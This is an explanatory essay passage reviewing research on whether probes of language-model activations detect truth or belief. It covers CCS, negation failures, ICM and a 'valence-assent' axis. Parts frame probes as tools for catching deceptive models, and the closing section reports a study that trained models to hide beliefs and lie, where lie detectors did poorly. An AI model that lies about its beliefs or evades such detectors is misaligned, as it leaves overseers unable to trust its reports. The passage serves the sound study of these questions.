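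The theorems show only that such probes exist. A linear probe can use only what varies along some direction in the activations, and training may never reach most of the 2ⁿ possibilities. Truth could still be the feature that training usually finds, but something about the model, the prompt or the training procedure would have to explain why.

### Banana, Shed and Alice

To see what training finds, Farquhar and colleagues used film reviews and asked whether each was positive or negative. Their main model was Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. They compared CCS with two simpler methods that don't penalise inconsistency. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the direction along which the activations vary most, and k-means sorts the activations into two clusters. All three methods classified ordinary reviews well.

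Farquhar and colleagues then added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy at classifying the reviews dropped to 50%, the same as guessing. PCA and k-means sorted the prompts mostly by the added word. The researchers trained CCS 50 times from different random starting values, and many of the resulting probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

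Real data seldom contain anything so artificial, so another experiment used a character's opinion instead. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies, then said she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The three methods predicted Alice's opinion but did poorly at predicting whether the review itself was positive. Results were similar for a version of the T5 model trained to follow instructions, but they were clear only when Alice repeated her view several times.

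This looks like the human simulator from the vault, because Alice's opinions are as consistent under negation as the truth is. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that the prompt contained "positive" or "negative" twice, once in Alice's opinion and once at the end, so the probe may have detected only whether the two words matched. The experiment shows that the probe did not detect the review's sentiment, but it leaves open whether the probe detected Alice's opinion or just matching words.

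A further experiment removed the matching words. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and the prompt included Alice's answers for earlier texts. She was right except on texts about companies, which she got wrong because she disliked capitalism. She gave no opinion on the final text. When that text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer she would have given, though they did well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly predicted the right answer. Matching words can't explain this result, but a rule that reverses answers about companies could.

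CCS and PCA also agreed with each other more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. PCA gives similar answers without the consistency penalty that is supposed to set CCS apart. CCS's results may therefore come mostly from building contrast pairs and finding the clearest difference within them.

### Probes that fail on "not"

Researchers can avoid some of these distractions by training a probe on statements with known truth values. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell did this with 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, elements, inventions and scientific facts. Probes trained on five of these subjects had high accuracy on the sixth, which they couldn't have achieved just by learning about one subject, such as cities.

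Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, repeated the experiment with the model LLaMA 30b and noticed that the statements contained almost no negations. When they added some, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", five of their six probes did worse than guessing. They then trained new probes on all the original statements, including the positive version of every negated test sentence, along with 550 labelled negations on another subject. The new probes still did poorly. In a later summary, they reported that accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

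A probe that ignored "not" would classify "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" as true and be wrong about every negated sentence. Scores below 50% suggest that the probes had learned something partly like that.

CCS did no better in their tests. Linear probes reached penalties of 0.002 to 0.004, close to the minimum, but were right only 53% to 56% of the time. More flexible probes at two of the three layers had learned to detect which sentence in each pair contained a negation, even though the researchers had subtracted the averages. Such a probe gives 1 to the sentence without "not" and 0 to the other, like the probe for "mentions an animal".

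CCS's numbers are also a poor measure of a model's confidence. A probe that gives 0.6 and 0.4 has a penalty of 0.16. Changing these to 0.99 and 0.01 lowers the penalty to 0.0001, whether or not anything in the model justifies the more extreme numbers.

Adding negations to the training data can rule out one feature that a probe might track instead of truth, but Levinstein and Herrmann list many others that would match the labels. These include being true and easy to verify online, being accepted by scientists, and being believed by most Westerners. Old misconceptions can help separate truth from common belief, but nobody has labels for the questions people most want to ask a very capable model.

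### A direction for truth and a direction for negation

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) investigated whether truth corresponds to one direction in a model's activations. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, report that the direction seemed to differ even between affirmative and negated sentences about cities. One explanation Marks and Tegmark considered was that models represent the truth of various kinds of sentence without having a single feature for truth. They also found that probes for sentences with more complicated logical structure worked better at later layers, which would make sense if the model evaluated the parts of a conjunction before the whole.

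Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024 that true and false sentences differ along two directions in a model's activations. The change from false to true goes the same way along the first direction whatever the sentence's form, but along the second it goes one way for affirmative sentences and the opposite way for negated ones. In a constructed example, an activation has only two numbers, x and y. Among affirmative sentences, the direction from false to true is (1, 2), so a probe trained on them alone computes x + 2y and classifies positive scores as true.

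| Sentence | Activation (x, y) | x + 2y | x alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, without "not" | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| False, without "not" | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| True, with "not" | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| False, with "not" | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The probe is right about every affirmative sentence and wrong about every negated one, although x alone would classify all four kinds correctly. A model may therefore have a general feature for truth even if a probe does poorly on negations, because the probe's training data may not have distinguished that feature from others. This explanation is less convincing because 550 labelled negations did not fix Levinstein and Herrmann's probes.

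Later research has turned to other forms of sentence. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) studied truth directions across logical transformations and found that probes trained on simple statements also worked on harder multiple-choice questions. This makes it less likely that such probes detect only features of short factual sentences.

A test with "and" can show that a probe tracks something other than truth, even if the probe passes every test with "not". Suppose that 60% of people believe A, 60% believe B, and only 20% believe both. A probe for what most people believe would label A and B true but "A and B" false, which a probe for truth can't do. A probe for one consistent person's beliefs, or for what is true in a particular novel, would still pass. Tests with "or" don't rule these probes out either, because logical tests can only rule out a probe for a feature that breaks the rules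 of logic somewhere.

### Four standards for belief

After their negative results, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards for counting an internal feature as a belief. A feature can meet these standards to different degrees.

| Standard | What it requires | What it helps to exclude | What can still pass it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The feature marks mostly true sentences as true where the model should know the answer | Features unrelated to the facts, such as "Banana" | "True and easy to verify online" |
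| Coherence | It respects "not", "and" and "or", and gives the same result when someone rewords a sentence | Probes that ignore "not" | "True in a certain story" |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works for every subject | Features that track the truth only about, say, cities | A widespread opinion about many subjects |
| Use | The model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, to decide what to output | Information that a probe can read but the model ignores | A feature with another meaning that guides the same answers |

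Accuracy has to come first, because an interpreter without some principle of charity could attribute any belief to the model. But researchers should test accuracy only on questions that they know the answers to and that the model could be expected to answer. They can test coherence on other questions too. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a feature for truth should still classify "The number is even or odd" as true.

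Uniformity is partly a matter of convenience. If a model stored truth in one direction for cities and in the opposite direction for numbers, it would still track the truth about both, but someone using a probe would need to know which subject a sentence was about. Herrmann and Levinstein expect that better methods could make a more complicated system like this usable.

Only the standard of use requires researchers to intervene. Marks and Tegmark changed activations along their candidate direction and got models to treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest extending this to decisions. If a model recommends an umbrella on a rainy day, researchers could push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then recommended a newspaper instead, that would be evidence that it had been relying on the belief.

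This standard is the hardest to test, because the effect of a belief depends on the model's goal. An honest model and a deceptive one both do better with true beliefs, but they use them to produce different answers. A model's answer to "Is the diamond there?" might also depend on a prediction of what its evaluator will accept, in which case changing that prediction would change the answer just as changing a belief about the diamond would. To tell the prediction from the belief, researchers have to look at decisions that the evaluator's opinion doesn't affect, such as whether to keep guarding the pedestal with the vault's machinery.

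### Labels that predict each other

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) relies on a richer kind of consistency. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed it to train models on labels that the models produce themselves. It reads the probabilities a model gives to possible labels, so it isn't a probe of activations, but it shares the hope that truth will stand out by its structure. It searches for the set of labels with the highest score, where

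score = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of inconsistencies).

To measure mutual predictability, it hides each label in turn, asks how probable the model finds it given all the other labelled examples, and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. The number α sets how much this counts. The search goes through these steps:

1. Give about eight examples random labels.
2. Pick another example and let the model choose the label it finds most probable in the light of the others.
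3. Repair any inconsistency, such as two different answers to the same sum that are both labelled "true".
4. Keep the change if the score rises. Sometimes keep it even if the score falls, but less often as the search goes on.

The results were so good that the researchers first suspected a mistake. They removed the correct labels from the data file and repeated the experiments, and a co-author replicated the findings with different code. Training on ICM's labels worked as well as training on correct labels for school mathematics problems and for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. It worked better than training on labels from paid annotators for judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless. It reached 80% accuracy at guessing an author's gender from a blog post, compared with an estimated 60% for people.

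Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM should fail. They had a model write pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and they always counted that poem as the better one. The instructions were only to pick the better poem, and ICM did no better than guessing.

Suppose there are ten labels. If they follow a concept of quality the model already has, the model might give each label a probability of 0.9 given the others, so the log probabilities add up to 10 × log₂ 0.9, or about −1.5. If they follow the rule about the sun and the model doesn't detect it, each label has a probability of 0.5, and the total is −10. The search therefore selects the labels based on quality, even though the labels about the sun are just as consistent with each other.

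Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give a theoretical account of this. They treat ICM and related methods as searches for the set of answers to which a pretrained model assigns the highest probability, and which it can therefore describe in the fewest bits. According to their theory, such a search succeeds when the probabilities the model assigns before the search are a good approximation to the process that produced the right answers. The model's earlier training then supplies much of the information that labels would otherwise provide.

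This account helps explain ICM's success on truth, but it also suggests that the success may not generalize. Where most texts agree on a falsehood, a set of labels that includes it could be highly predictable. The result on TruthfulQA is evidence that this happens less often than one might fear, since the benchmark's questions target such falsehoods. But those misconceptions have well-known corrections, which the model could have read.

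### When another feature is more salient than truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested how much such methods depend on truth being the most noticeable feature. They compared CCS, PCA, probes trained on easy labelled statements, and several combinations. Instead of ICM, they used a method that needs less compute and repeatedly shows the model its own earlier labels. Earlier work had found the two methods' labels about equally accurate.

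One test used pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. The researchers chose one solution from each pair at random and altered either it or the prompt. When the prompt stated that a character agreed with the chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation changed most scores by less than 5 points, and changing the grammatical tense changed most by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the character's agreement lowers accuracy more because it is more salient to the model.

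Another test used political statements labelled separately for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked about leaning, every method's answers matched leaning better than accuracy. When it asked about accuracy, the answers still matched leaning better for every method except combinations of many PCA probes. Someone who tested a method only on the question about leaning would conclude that it followed the prompt.

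The methods also gave confident scores to claims that had no right answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with claims about what society ought to do, and hoped the social claims would get middling scores, which would amount to no answer. They measured how much of the overall spread in scores came from the mathematics. A figure of 50% would mean that the scores for the social claims were spread just as widely, and the figure was below 60% for every method without full labels. This isn't surprising for CCS, because its confidence penalty discourages middling scores.

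Probes trained on easy labelled statements did well in one difficult setting, which was telling malicious computer commands from safe ones when nearly all the available examples were safe. With the larger of two Llama models, such a probe ranked a safe example above a malicious one 87% of the time, while no other method exceeded 75%. With the smaller model, the probe did so only 67% of the time. No method was reliable across all the tests. In real use, testers would not have the labels needed to notice a failure, so they might mistake a probe that detects political leaning for one that detects truth.

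### One axis for the true and the good

A probe can confuse political leaning with truth. Lu, Song and Wang (2025) claim in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* that a model's own judgments of what is true and what is good run along a single axis. They mainly studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which they asked to support or oppose value statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option". At layer 28 of 48, the direction along which the activations varied most accounted for 26.3% of the variation and had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's decisions.

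They then added multiples of this direction to the model's activations during other tasks:

- Judgments of whether news headlines were positive or negative shifted with the added direction.
- In choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", the model's preference shifted. In choices such as "apple" or "banana", it didn't change significantly.
- When the researchers pushed the model towards the wrong answer about alphabetical order, it often invented reasons for that answer. To defend the claim that "ice" comes before "house", it asserted that "i" comes before "h".
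- When they pushed it towards "no" on a factual question about toads and frogs, it listed differences between the animals. When they pushed it towards "yes", it cited their place in the same biological group.

The interventions affected value and sentiment judgments in all eight models tested. This is good evidence that the direction influences several kinds of answer, but it is less clear that the direction represents truth.

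Lu and colleagues also measured how far true and false statements about the order of letters lay along the axis from the value task and along an axis derived from the letter task itself. The two sets of measurements had a correlation of 0.995. Two axes can give highly correlated measurements without being almost identical. If all true statements lay at (1, 1) and all false ones at (−1, −1), measurements along the horizontal and vertical axes would correlate perfectly, although the axes are at right angles. The correlation shows that both axes separate the true statements from the false ones, but the interventions are stronger evidence that the axes have something in common.

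The axis may instead mark assent. Where a model is usually right, it mostly assents to true statements, so an axis for assent will also separate true from false. The researchers lean towards this reading, as the name "Valence-Assent Axis" suggests. In smaller models, the axis matched the models' own responses better than it matched the correct labels, which the researchers interpret as a sign that it reflects internal confidence more than correctness.

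The axis might instead prepare a favourable response in general. It is less likely to prepare only the word "yes", because some tasks used the letters A and B, or M and N, as answers, and others used a scale from 0 to 9. Lu and colleagues predict that the axis should have little influence on a question such as "3 + 8 = ?", which calls for no endorsement. A test with "Is it false that b comes before a?" would also help, because a correct model answers "yes" while rejecting the statement inside the question.

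An axis for assent in a model's activations would work like Frege's vertical stroke, which goes in front of any content that someone holds to be true. A probe that reads this axis could show that the model accepts something, but not whether it accepts that the door is locked or that the sensor reads "locked".

### What a probe has to pass

Suppose someone claims that a probe detects whether a model judges the door to be locked. They should fix the layer, the prompt and which end of the scale means "true" before the final test, because using the test answers to choose them would bias the result. The probe should work on negations, conjunctions, disjunctions and rewordings, including forms absent from its training data. When the model has no information about the door, the probe should give a score near the middle of the scale.

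The probe also has to match the model's judgement when that judgement is wrong. If the tampered sensor has misled a model that judges the door, the probe should output "true". A probe's accuracy can therefore count in its favour only on questions where there are separate reasons to think the model knows the answer.

Test cases in which truth differs from the other things a probe might track matter more than high average accuracy. The prompt can contain a guard's opinion that contradicts a photograph of the door, or make the true answer unwelcome. When the model has evidence that the sensor's reading doesn't match the door's actual state, the probe's score should follow what that evidence indicates about the door. If the tester then changes the feature in the model's activations, the model's actions should change along with its answers. For example, it might send a delivery robot to another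 entrance.

Finally, if a probe reads a model's judgments, it should still work when the model's output contradicts what it believes. To test this, Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and checked those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. He tried four lie detectors. Two were probes of activations, a third used the probabilities of the models' outputs, and the fourth judged the written reasoning. When 31 open-weight models lied because a prompt had given them a reason to, all four detectors did better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, the probes and the probability-based detector did much worse. The fourth detector averaged 82% accuracy over lies and honest answers, partly because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs showed up in their reasoning, the only beliefs he could verify. He concludes that current lie detectors can't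 support confident claims about what a model believes.
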